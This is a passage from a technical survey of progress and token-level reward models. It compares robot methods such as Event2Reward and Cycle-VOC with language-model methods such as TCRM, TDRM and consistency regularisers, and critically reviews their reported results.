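Engineers can leave out demonstrations like this one and train only on clean ones, but then the model's training data contains no falling cups, while a policy in training will drop many. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Event2Reward* that such a model may keep predicting progress while the robot moves further from completing the task. Labelling failed attempts by time would be even worse, because the last frame would get a label of 1 with the cup on the floor.

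Some methods create artificial setbacks by playing demonstrations backwards. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a real drop happens forwards in time. A reversed demonstration of lifting a cup shows the gripper lowering it gently, and it can't show the cup lying on its side if no demonstration contains that. Comparisons between whole trajectories can use real failures, but they don't show when the cup fell.

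### Relations from stalls, drops and recoveries

Nie and colleagues observe that people can see a dropped cup is further from the shelf than a held one, even if they can't say whether the task is 10% or 20% complete. Their method, Event2Reward, therefore uses time labels for trajectories that succeed without incident and comparisons between moments for the others.

The model takes as input the instruction, an image from the start of the attempt, the five latest images and, where available, an image of the finished task. It assigns probabilities to 101 progress values from 0 to 1, and the score $p_t$ is the average of these values weighted by their probabilities.

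Annotators mark four kinds of event for the comparisons. Each event has a reference moment $a$, and a recovery also has a moment $r$ when the robot has regained what it lost. The penalties are as follows, where $[z]_+ = \max(z,0)$.

| Event | Required score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | within 0.02 of the reference | $[\lvert p_t-\bar p_a\rvert-0.02]_+^2$ |
| Regression, later recovered | below both references | $[p_t-\min(\bar p_a,\bar p_r)+m_e]_+^2$ |
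| No further progress | no higher than the reference | $[p_t-\bar p_a]_+^2$ |
| Regression, never recovered | at least 0.1 below the reference | $[p_t-\bar p_a+0.1]_+^2$ |

The margin $m_e$ is normally 0.1. It shrinks to half the lower reference score when that score is below 0.2, because $p_t$ can't go below zero.

In the cup example, suppose the model still gives the time-label scores of 0.5 before the drop, 0.6 after it and 0.9 when the cup is back near the shelf. The penalty is $(0.6-0.5+0.1)^2 = 0.04$, and it falls to zero once the dropped cup scores 0.4 or less. The penalty is zero at both 0.4 and 0.1, so the exact score has to come from time labels on similar scenes, such as a cup on the table at the start of a clean demonstration.

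The bars over the reference scores mean that training treats them as constants when computing the gradient of the penalty. Otherwise the model could also lower the penalty by raising the score of the moment before the drop. The model recomputes the references as it changes, but each penalty directly adjusts only the later score.

The joint objective is

$$L = \lambda_p L_{\text{progress}} + \lambda_{\text{rel}} L_{\text{rel}} + \lambda_t L_{\text{trend}}.$$

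The first term fits the time labels. The second averages the penalties within each event and then across events, so a long stall counts no more than a short one. The third trains an extra output to classify recent images as showing rising, flat or falling progress. In the main training run, the weights are 1, 10 and 1. Moments in the relation term get no time labels, so training never involves the kind of contradictory labels that POISE was designed to repair.

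Nie and colleagues inspected about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592, of which 65% were failures. GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators labelled the events independently. On 8,146 trajectories from one source, their main category labels matched 87.6% of the time. Reviewers examined 1,370 doubtful cases from that source and favoured the human label in 1,079 and the GPT-5.6 Sol label in 230, so human annotation improved the labels.

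### Which labels help a policy learn

Nie and colleagues compared kinds of label on four tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. Every reward model started from the same checkpoint, which had been trained on time labels from 2,000 clean successes, and was then trained for 2,000 more updates on different labels. The preferences and the relations came from the same 2,559 additional trajectories. Each preference paired a success with a failure on the same task.

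Policies then trained on the finished reward models for 1.2 million steps, with five random seeds per task. In the table, "during training" is the success rate averaged over the whole run, so policies that learn earlier score higher. "Falls recognised" is the share of moments after a permanent setback that score lower than the moment before the setback. "Score range" is the average gap between the highest and lowest scores in a trajectory.

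| Labels in the second phase | Success during training | Success at the end | Falls recognised | Score range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned reward | 14.9% | 27.1% | – | – |
| Time labels | 19.6% | 46.1% | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Time labels and trajectory preferences | 19.4% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 0.568 |
| Relations | 8.3% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 0.002 |
| Time labels and relations | 36.7% | 74.7% | 54.5% | 0.510 |

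Adding trajectory preferences made almost no difference to the policies, although the model had learned the preferences well. It ranked the successful trajectory higher in 95.0% of held-out comparisons, averaged over ten tasks. But these rankings came from a separate output, while the policy's reward came from the progress output. The two outputs share most of the network, but nothing in training forces them to agree, so high held-out accuracy didn't lead to useful rewards for single steps. The experiment doesn't test applying preferences directly to the sum of the step rewards, as D-REX does.

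Adding relations nearly doubled the average success rate during training. A control run used the same mixture of trajectories with the relation loss switched off and reached only 19.1%, so the mixture can't explain the gain. The gap between time labels alone and time labels with relations is about three standard errors across seeds. But each kind of label had only one reward model, so some of the gap may come from luck in training the reward model.

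Even with the best combination, the score dropped for only 54.5% of the sampled moments after a setback. The preference model did better than time labels on this measure but did not produce better policies, so the measure is only a rough guide to usefulness.

With relations alone, the scores collapsed to between 0.001 and 0.005. The formulas suggest this happened because three of the four penalties can only push scores down and, with the gradients stopped, nothing pushes the references up. If every score is zero, three of the penalties vanish and the fourth is only 0.01. Time labels prevent the collapse by requiring a score of 1 at completion. Letting gradients reach the references might also help, but Nie and colleagues don't report such a test. With scores this small, the learned reward has almost no effect, and the shortfall relative to training without a learned reward is within the variation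 between seeds.

### LIBERO and real robots

Nie and colleagues then compared the full system with two earlier reward models, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine, on all 40 tasks in four LIBERO suites. Robometer learns from time labels, success labels and trajectory preferences, and Robo-Dopamine estimates the progress between two images. The table shows the success rate at the end of training.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
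|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

Event2Reward improved on the plain success reward by an average of 18.2 percentage points across the suites. Of the two earlier models, Robometer is the fairer comparison because it adapted to each suite with the same 200 trajectories as Event2Reward, whereas Robo-Dopamine had one demonstration per task.

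The benefit of the large annotated dataset is less certain. Without training on it, success on the Object suite fell from 72.2% to 70.1%, still well above Robometer. The dataset raised average success during training by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to 9.2. Most of the advantage over Robometer on this suite therefore seems to come from other parts of the system, possibly including the annotated trajectories from the target tasks.

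On real robots, Nie and colleagues adapted the model to each task with five successful and five flawed trajectories. Marking the events in the flawed ones took about a minute per task. After 30 minutes of policy training, average success on three insertion tasks, such as pushing a plug into a socket, was 60.0%, compared with 37.8% with Robometer and 23.3% with the success reward alone. On three tasks such as stacking bowls, the success rates were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%, in the same order. Each figure averages three training runs per task, with 20 test attempts per run. In a separate comparison with one run per method, the robot achieved ten successful plug insertions in a row after 15 minutes with Event2Reward and after about 45 minutes without it.

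### Why a wrong score does limited harm

Event2Reward uses its score $p_t$ as a shaping potential, adding $\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$ to the success reward at each step. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even if the scores are wrong, provided the potential is zero when the episode ends and the state includes all the model's inputs, here the recent images as well as the current one. Using $p_t$ itself as the reward could change the best policy. A robot that held the cup just below the shelf at a score of 0.9 for 100 steps would receive a total reward of 90, compared with a success reward of 1.

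Suppose the robot drops the cup and never picks it up, but a faulty model keeps raising the score, from 0.5 to 0.6 at the drop and to 0.9 by the end. The potential then returns to zero. Without discounting, the shaping rewards are +0.1, +0.3 and −0.9, which add up to −0.5. They would also have added up to −0.5 if the robot had held on to the cup and finished, but it would have earned the success reward as well, so it gains nothing by dropping the cup.

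But a policy has to learn this from a limited number of attempts. The reward of 0.1 comes right after the drop, and the −0.9 that cancels it comes at the end of the episode. The learning algorithm has to trace that loss back through all the steps in between, which shaping should have made easier. The LIBERO results fit this explanation. On the Goal suite, policies trained with Robometer's scores did 10 points worse than those trained on the success reward alone, although shaping did not change which policy was best.

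The guarantee also depends on the success reward being correct, and on the real robots a human judge gave that reward. It doesn't cover other uses of progress scores, such as choosing which attempts to keep as training data.

### Falling scores before a correction

When a person stops a robot to correct it, the moments before the intervention are evidence that something was going wrong. The later of these moments probably deserve lower scores, whereas later moments in a demonstration are assumed to deserve higher ones. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested two versions of this idea on 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects.

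Under the steady-decline hypothesis, the value $V$ that the person assigns to the robot's behaviour falls at every step until the intervention at time $t_c$:

$$V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}) \quad \text{for all } t < t_c.$$

Alternatively, the value may rise to a peak and then fall. Since the time of the peak is unknown, training alternates between estimating the most likely peak in each trajectory and refitting the values.

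Either hypothesis can supply comparisons between neighbouring moments or between all pairs of moments on the same slope. A steady decline over 100 moments gives 99 comparisons between neighbours or 4,950 between all pairs. Wang and Fitzgerald tested how well the learned values identified the intended goal position and predicted the time left until the intervention. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

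| Hypothesis and comparisons | Goal error (KL divergence) | Timing error |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline, neighbours | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Steady decline, all pairs | 0.216 | 1.14 s |
| Rise then fall, neighbours | 0.239 | 1.11 s |
| Rise then fall, all pairs | 0.500 | 1.20 s |

Comparisons between neighbouring moments did better under both hypotheses. Wang and Fitzgerald suggest that an intervention is better evidence of local changes than of a complete ordering of the moments before it.

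Steady decline could give better results even if people's opinions don't fall steadily. A value that falls at a constant rate tracks the time left until the intervention, so it would predict the timing well even if the person had been satisfied until the last second. The rise-then-fall version also requires estimating the peak, and wrong estimates add noise to its training labels.

The person's actions after stepping in were more informative about the goal. Comparing points along the corrected path with the matching points on the robot's planned path gave a goal error of 0.073, but this comparison predicted timing less well than steady decline did. A model with a separate value function for each source did well on both tests. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't train a policy on the learned values, so it's unknown whether those values would reduce the need for corrections.

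### Testing progress scores

The usual test of a progress model is value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the scores and times of moments sampled from a successful trajectory. A VOC of 1 means that the score rises from each sampled moment to the next, by any amount.

A score that only tracks elapsed time therefore gets a perfect VOC of 1, as the time labels do in the dropped-cup table. The score that follows the cup gets only 0.71 because it correctly falls when the cup is dropped. On clean demonstrations, VOC can't distinguish the two kinds of score, since time and progress rise together.

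*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot reward models, adds a test called Cycle-VOC. The test plays a successful trajectory forwards and then backwards, and averages two rank correlations, one with rising progress in the first half and one with falling progress in the second. A baseline that always rises with time scores a perfect 100 on VOC but 0 on Cycle-VOC.

Some trained models behave much like this baseline. TOPReward-32B bases its score on the probability that a vision-language model gives to an affirmative answer about whether the task is complete. It scored 93.6 on VOC and 25.3 on Cycle-VOC. If it ordered the forward half as well as it did in the ordinary test, its correlation in the reversed half was about −43, so its scores tended to rise while the video showed the task being undone. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was prompted to lower its estimate when completed work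 was undone, scored 98.5 on VOC and 96.2 on Cycle-VOC.

Reversed video is easier to score correctly than a real mistake. In another test, Liu and colleagues used matched trajectories in which the robot ignores an error, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. A model gets credit for a trajectory only if its score moves in the right direction at every stage. GPT-6.1 Sol did this for 32.5% of trajectories, compared with 16.8% for random scores. The best model, a version of Robo-Dopamine, reached 38.8%. Several models raised their scores when the robot began a correction but didn't lower them when the correction failed.

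Liang and colleagues found the same weakness in 1,117 videos of real robots, labelled to show when each task condition held. None of the 27 evaluators they tested tracked losses of progress reliably, though they didn't test Event2Reward. Dropped objects were easier to detect than misplaced ones, which look like progress unless the model compares them with the instruction. GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two images at a time, was best overall at telling gains from losses. It detected 36% of the losses, and about a third of the losses it reported were real.

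## Making scores for partial and complete responses agree

A language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a half-written response is like a robot's attempt at a task partway through. The reward model processes the tokens in the same order and can output a score after each one, but the usual Bradley–Terry loss includes only the final score. The earlier scores come from the same network, but the loss does not require them to reflect how good the partial response is.

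Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can minimise this loss while giving partial responses arbitrary scores. For example, it could output 0 after every token except the last.

This does no harm if engineers score only finished responses, for instance to pick the best of several, but it matters when they score incomplete ones. In guided decoding, they add the reward model's score to the language model's log-probability for each candidate next token, so the all-zero model would influence only the last token. Tree search, which extends the most promising partial solutions, has the same problem, as does any attempt to find where a response went wrong.

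### What an unfinished response is worth

Rashid and colleagues proposed also training on partial responses, giving each one the label of the full response it came from. Their follow-up describes a flaw in this method. Suppose response A is the best, B is second, and C and D are worse but begin with the same words as A. The data rank A over B, B over C and B over D. The opening shared by A, C and D loses to B's opening in two of these three comparisons, so it gets the lower score even though it can lead to the best response.

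A more common target is the expected final score, averaged over the ways the response might continue. This average depends on which model writes the rest. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, where one opening leads to a final score of 6 or −6 with equal probability and another always leads to 4. The expected scores are 0 and 4, so guided decoding avoids the first opening, even though it could have led to 6. If the language model reached 6 more than five times in six, the first opening would have the higher expected score. Rashid and colleagues consider it a mistake to improve a language model with scores that depend on that same model, so they score each opening by its best possible completion, which gives the first opening a 6. This is too optimistic for a language model that can't reliably find the best completion.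 A model that ends at −6 half the time does better on average with the second opening.

### The look-ahead and smoothness terms

Alex Nikulkov of Meta chose the expected final score as the target. The method in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss. Let $r_k$ be the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ the final score. For each response, the penalties are

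$$L_{\text{LA}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{sm}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1} - \text{sg}[r_k]\big)^2.$$

The look-ahead term $L_{\text{LA}}$ compares every earlier score with the final one, and the smoothness term $L_{\text{sm}}$ compares each score with the next. The symbol sg means "stop gradient", so training treats the value in brackets as a constant and adjusts only the earlier score. The method needs no new labels or changes to the network.

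The table applies both terms to three traces that end at 4.

| Scores after each token | Smoothness | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 1, 5, 4 | 42 | 26 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 30 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |

The smoothness term strongly favours the steady climb over the jagged trace. The look-ahead term slightly favours the jagged trace, because it gets close to 4 sooner. Together they favour the steady climb unless the look-ahead weight is more than 9.5 times the smoothness weight. Nikulkov used weights of 0.1 for smoothness and 0.01 for look-ahead. As printed, both terms are sums over tokens, so they count for more in long responses. Engineers who average over tokens instead will need different weights.

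The constant trace has no penalty at all, but the model can't produce it for every response, because it has to score an opening without knowing the ending. Suppose two responses share an opening and end at +4 and −4. The opening gets a single score $v$, and if both endings are equally likely, the average look-ahead penalty is

$$\tfrac12(4-v)^2 + \tfrac12(-4-v)^2 = 16 + v^2,$$

which is lowest at $v = 0$. In general, if $Z$ is the final score,

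$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-v)^2\big] = \text{Var}(Z) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Z]-v\big)^2.$$

The variance doesn't depend on $v$, so the best score for any opening is the expected final score. If three quarters of the continuations ended at +4 and the rest averaged −4, the best score would be 2.

Working backwards from the end shows that the smoothness term leads to the same answer. The best score one token before the end is the expected final score. The best score two tokens before the end is the expected value of that score, which is again the expected final score, because an average of averages is the overall average. So the two terms penalise imperfect traces differently but have the same minimum. Real datasets seldom contain the same long opening twice, so the averaging depends on the network giving similar openings similar scores.

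### Why the gradients stop

Without stopped gradients, the smoothness term would pull each score towards the previous score as well as the next. Suppose the two responses have the same endings as before, with five tokens each, and differ from the third token onwards. With stopped gradients, the best scores for the worse response are 0, 0, −4, −4, −4. The whole drop comes at the token where the responses first differ, so the decisive token is easy to identify. Without stopped gradients, the best scores are 0, 0, −1.3, −2.7, −4, because spreading the drop over three steps reduces the sum of squares from 16 to 5.3.

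The stopped gradient in the look-ahead term is meant to keep poorly informed early scores from affecting the final one. Nikulkov writes that final accuracy falls faster without it as the weight increases, but the published tables show the reverse. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy on complete responses is 88.3% with the stopped gradient and 90.8% without it. At a weight of 1, the figures are 72.8% and 83.8%. Either the tables' labels are swapped or stopping the gradient lowered accuracy at high weights. At the weight Nikulkov chose, 0.01, the difference is only 0.1 percentage points.

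### The match with value learning

In reinforcement learning, a value function predicts the total future reward from the current state. Two standard methods for training it are Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning. After an attempt ends, Monte Carlo learning moves each earlier prediction towards the total reward that followed it. Temporal-difference learning moves each prediction towards the prediction one step later plus any reward received in between. If the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted, the Monte Carlo loss has the same form as the look-ahead term, and the temporal-difference loss has the same form as the smoothness term.

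Ordinary value learning uses rewards from the environment as its target, whereas here the target is the reward model's own final score, which it is learning at the same time. If the model overrates long responses, the penalties teach it to predict high scores as soon as a response looks likely to be long, so the partial and complete scores can agree and still both be wrong.

The scores can also provide a reward for each token. As with Event2Reward's progress scores, this reward should be the change in score, not the score itself. Starting from 0, the changes add up to the final score, which is 4 for both traces in the table. Using the scores themselves as rewards would give the jagged trace a total of 14 and the steady one a total of 10.

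### Accuracy halfway through a response

Nikulkov trained on 90% of Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public set of about 80,000 comparisons, and tested on the rest. In the table, "Middle" means that the model compares two responses after reading half of each. ImplicitPRM, an earlier method, trains a language model directly on the preferences and scores a partial response by how much more probable training made it.

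| Base model | Final: plain | Final: TCRM | Middle: plain | Middle: TCRM | Middle: ImplicitPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 89.7% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% | 78.3% |
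| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% | 79.8% |

Without the penalties, most of the models do little better than chance halfway through a response. With them, Qwen3 4B's accuracy at that point rises from 50.4% to 78.1%, while its accuracy on complete responses falls from 90.3% to 89.7%. The other models lose at most 0.1 points on complete responses. ImplicitPRM is more accurate than TCRM halfway through on three of the four smallest Qwen models, but it is consistently 6 to 11 points less accurate on complete responses.

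Testing each penalty separately on Llama 3.1 8B shows that a smooth trace can still be uninformative. The smoothness term, at a weight of 0.1, cut the average squared change between tokens from 7.98 to 0.05 but raised middle accuracy only from 53.4% to 61.1%. This is probably because each comparison carries information back by only one token, which makes learning slow over hundreds of tokens. The look-ahead term, at a weight of 0.01, reached 77.9%. Using both terms gave 84.7%, more than either achieved alone at any weight tested.

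The gains carry over unevenly to other data. A model trained on the Skywork data reached a middle accuracy of 71.1% on UltraFeedback but only 58.0% on Helpful-Harmless, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. For complete responses, the average score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, was higher than with the plain loss for Qwen3 8B (53.2 against 47.4) and the 32B model (74.4 against 73.4), but lower for the 14B model (71.1 against 72.2).

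Nikulkov also tested whether the partial scores are expectations of the final score. Early scores were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones, and the errors shrank as the responses went on. True expectations can show the same pattern. In the example with endings of +4 and −4, the correct opening score of 0 is 4 too low for one response and 4 too high for the other. The correlation between the current score and the change still to come is stronger evidence. It would be zero for true expectations, but it was positive, so high scores tended to rise further and low ones to fall further. The partial scores apparently responded too weakly to the text so far.

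### Finding the first wrong step

For mathematics, engineers often use a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution, instead of an outcome reward model, which judges only the final answer. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so a model that could learn to judge steps from final answers alone would be useful.

The usual test is ProcessBench, which *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes as a collection of solutions by various language models to problems from four sets of increasing difficulty. The reward model has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores 0.

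For this test, Nikulkov retrained the Llama model on maths solutions with labels for the final answer only.

| Model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | steps | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | steps | 73.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | steps | 42.1 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B, maths data | final answers | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, Llama 3.1 8B | final answers | 43.2 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B, general data | preferences | 23.7 |

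TCRM scores 1.7 points above ImplicitPRM and about 30 points below the best step-labelled models. The base models differ, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Step labels also vary in quality. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low F1 for a model trained on pseudo-labels and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this test.

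The expected final score may also be the wrong target. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that it reflects what happens after a step, not whether the step itself is correct. In one of Nikulkov's examples, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers contained 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the mistake and partly recovered as the later numbers turned out right. That recovery makes sense for a prediction of the final score, but a detector for the first error should stay low, because later correct steps don't remove the error.

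Jia and colleagues also learn from final answers, but combine the error probabilities $p_t$ of the partial solutions in a way that emphasises the largest:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

With probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and $\alpha = 0.2$, the formula gives 0.87, whereas the plain average is 0.37. Taking the maximum failed in the first experiments because the model soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step, where the complete solution is enough to predict whether the answer is wrong. The formula avoids this by giving every step some weight.

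Some steps, such as an odd detour that the solution later uses, can be judged only in hindsight. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore let the model read the later steps too. This reduced the share of cases where it put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%. Their 14-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 75.8, while o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.9 when prompted to act as the judge. Reading ahead requires no extra generation for finished solutions, but during a search the system must first complete each candidate.

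### One model for reward and value

PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, needs a value model that predicts the final reward from each partial response. This is usually a separate network, trained alongside the policy. Since TCRM already makes this prediction, it can serve as both the reward model and the value model. Nikulkov compared ordinary PPO with two versions that use TCRM this way, on eight graphics processors. One keeps TCRM frozen, and the other trains a small set of additional weights, a LoRA adapter, for the value predictions.

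| Set-up | Peak memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 75.1 GB | 66.4 s |
| TCRM with adapter | 54.9 GB | 67.7 s |
| Frozen TCRM | 54.8 GB | 54.1 s |

Both versions use 27% less memory, but only the frozen one saves time, taking 19% less per step. In the main quality test, Gemini 3 Pro compared the adapter version's responses with those of ordinary PPO on 1,000 prompts. It preferred the adapter version in 33.7% of cases and ordinary PPO in 34.3%. The rest were ties or depended on the order of presentation. Nikulkov calls the two equivalent, but a sample of this size can't rule out a difference of about 5 percentage points either way. The evidence for the frozen version is that another reward model gave its responses comparable scores.

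It is surprising that a frozen value model works at all, because expected scores change as the policy changes during training. TCRM's accuracy from the start may partly make up for this, since an ordinary value model needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. The policy also stayed closer to the starting model in this run, which would have kept the old predictions useful for longer.

### Temporal-difference targets for step labels

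Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, use temporal differences in a process reward model that has step labels. The target for step $t$ combines the rewards of the next $n$ steps with the model's own score $V$ after them:

$$v_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V_{t+n}.$$

A correct step scores between 1 and 2 and a wrong one between −10 and 0, depending on its length. The target is then clamped between 0 and 1 during training.

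The clamp removes most of the temporal difference. With $n = 1$, a correct step has a target of at least 1 before clamping, so it is clamped to 1 whatever comes later. A wrong step gets 0 unless its reward is above −1, which the formula allows for only about a fifth of the possible lengths. If the experiments used the formulas as printed, the one-step version was trained on targets close to ordinary step labels. With a larger $n$, a wrong step can also lower the targets of the correct steps just before it to 0, which makes the error harder to locate.

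Zhang and colleagues measured smoothness with an average local Lipschitz constant, the change in score between neighbouring steps divided by the distance between them. It was 0.274 for TDRM and 0.333 for a model trained on plain step labels. But they describe the distance as the cosine similarity of the two steps' internal representations, which is highest when the steps are most alike. Similar steps have a similarity near 1, so the measure mostly reflects the average change in score. TDRM also gave lower scores to steps that the plain model rated highly, and a narrower range of scores would reduce the constant even if the model were no more consistent.

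The results in search are modest. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, choosing the best of 1,024 solutions gave 58.4% correct with TDRM, 56.2% with plain step labels (11 fewer problems) and 54.8% with final-answer labels. The published gain of up to 6.6% is relative to the final-answer model's score. With Llama 3.1 8B and only 128 solutions to choose from, plain step labels did better than TDRM, at 44.4% against 43.2%. In tree search, the reported relative gain is up to 23.7%.

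For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues combined TDRM with a rule that checks the final answer, giving TDRM a weight of 0.2 and the rule 0.8. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. The "TDRM only" figures come from a separate ablation which, judging by its labels, used the temporal-difference model without the rule.

| Policy | Rule only | Plain step labels only | TDRM only | Rule and TDRM |
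|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.3 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35.8 | 35.1 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.9 | 45.6 | 27.5 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.2 | 46.4 | 39.3 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.1 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 67.4 |
| GLM4-9B | 40.8 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 41.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 75.0 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 76.7 |

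Combining TDRM with the rule worked best for all eight policies, but the experiment doesn't show that smoother scores were the reason. No run combined the rule with plain step labels, and without the rule, TDRM did much worse than plain step labels on three of the policies. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the 2.7-point gain over the rule comes from one benchmark, AIME 2024, where the policy solved 11 of 30 problems instead of 7. The two smallest policies collapsed when trained on plain step labels alone and also did badly with TDRM alone, so a learned process reward seems safest as a minor addition to a reliable check of the answer.

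### Agreement weighted by next-token probability

An almost certain next token adds almost no information, so the expected score should barely change when it appears. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its regulariser on this idea. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the score after the next token is 0.8. If that token has a probability of 0.95, the score before it must lie between 0.76 and 0.81, whatever scores the other possible tokens would lead to. If its probability is 0.1, the score before it could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.98.

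The loss doesn't penalise the difference between neighbouring scores directly. For a preferred response it is

$$-\sum_k p_k\Big[\text{sg}[\hat r_k]\log \hat r_{k-1} + \text{sg}[\hat r_{k-1}]\log \hat r_k\Big],$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ according to a separate language model. The score $\hat r_k$ is the logistic function of the raw score minus the rejected response's average raw score. For a rejected response, $1-\hat r$ takes the place of $\hat r$.

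Like the first proposal by Rashid and colleagues, the loss pushes every partial score towards the label of the whole response, but it pushes harder when the neighbouring score already agrees with the label. For example, neighbouring scores of 0.3 and 0.8 in a preferred response both rise, but the loss pushes the lower one about nine times as hard, so they move closer together. When neither score supports the label yet, the loss pushes both weakly, which probably keeps the model from having to predict the outcome from an uninformative opening.

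Zhou and colleagues added the regulariser to GRM, the reward model by Yang and colleagues that preserves the network's ability to generate text. The table shows average RewardBench scores for Gemma 2B trained on 40,000 comparisons.

| Training | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| GRM | 73.0 |
| GRM with a penalty on absolute score differences | 73.3 |
| Full method without the neighbour's score | 73.5 |
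| Full method without next-token probabilities | 75.2 |
| Full method | 75.8 |

Weighting by the neighbour's score produces most of the gain. The next-token probabilities, which motivated the method, add only 0.6 points. Penalising the differences directly, the simplest form of smoothing, hardly helps.

With Llama 3 8B and more data, the score after the last token improved only from 86.3 to 86.8. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores over the final tokens, giving later ones more weight, GRM scored 86.8 and the new method 89.1. This suggests that the new method's scores for partial responses contain useful information that its final score lacks. The method increased training time per step from 4.6 to 5.4 seconds for the 2B model.

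The benefits for policies were small. Zhou and colleagues used each reward model to choose pairs of responses, then trained a separate policy on each model's pairs. On about 500 prompts, a stronger reward model scored the new policy's response higher in 50.6% of comparisons and the GRM policy's higher in 47.3%. In maths, when the new reward model picked the best of up to 16 solutions by Llama 3 8B, an average of 48.6% of its picks were correct, compared with 46.7% for GRM.

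### When one token decides

A single wrong digit can ruin a solution, so a reward model that scores partial responses should lower its score when one appears. But even a perfectly accurate expected score may barely drop if the language model usually makes that mistake, because the earlier score already includes its probability. Suppose a solution ends at −4 with the mistake and at +4 without it. If the model makes the mistake one time in ten, the score just before is 3.2, and the mistake lowers it by 7.2. If it makes the mistake nine times in ten, the score is already −3.2, and the mistake lowers it by only 0.8. No choice of penalty weights can change this, but comparing the wrong token with the right one at the same position gives the full gap of 8 in both cases.

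Weighting by next-token probability has a similar effect. An unlikely word gets a low weight, so the score can change freely there, which is sensible if that word is the error. But language models also write wrong digits with high confidence, and in those cases the weighting most strongly encourages the scores before and after the mistake to agree.

Smoothing can also spread a drop in score over several tokens. Zhou and colleagues show the scores for two nearly identical answers on how to deal with people who disagree with you, one recommending respect and kindness and the other recommending ignoring people and being cruel. The score falls only slightly at "ignore" and more sharply at "cruel". Smoothing may explain the small initial drop, but the drop may also be a reasonable judgement, since advice that starts with ignoring people can still end well, and one example isn't enough to tell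 which explanation is right.

Accuracy on complete responses is a poor measure of such blurring. In Nikulkov's tests, raising the smoothness weight from 0.1 to 3 lowered accuracy only from 92.4% to 91.5%, while the average squared change between tokens fell from 0.05 to 0.01. Engineers can check for blurring more directly by taking pairs of responses that differ in one decisive token and measuring how far the score falls at that token and how many more tokens it takes to reach its final level. If the fall spreads over more tokens as the smoothness weight increases, the weight is too high for finding errors, even if the model still ranks complete responses well.

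## Limiting how much small input changes move the reward

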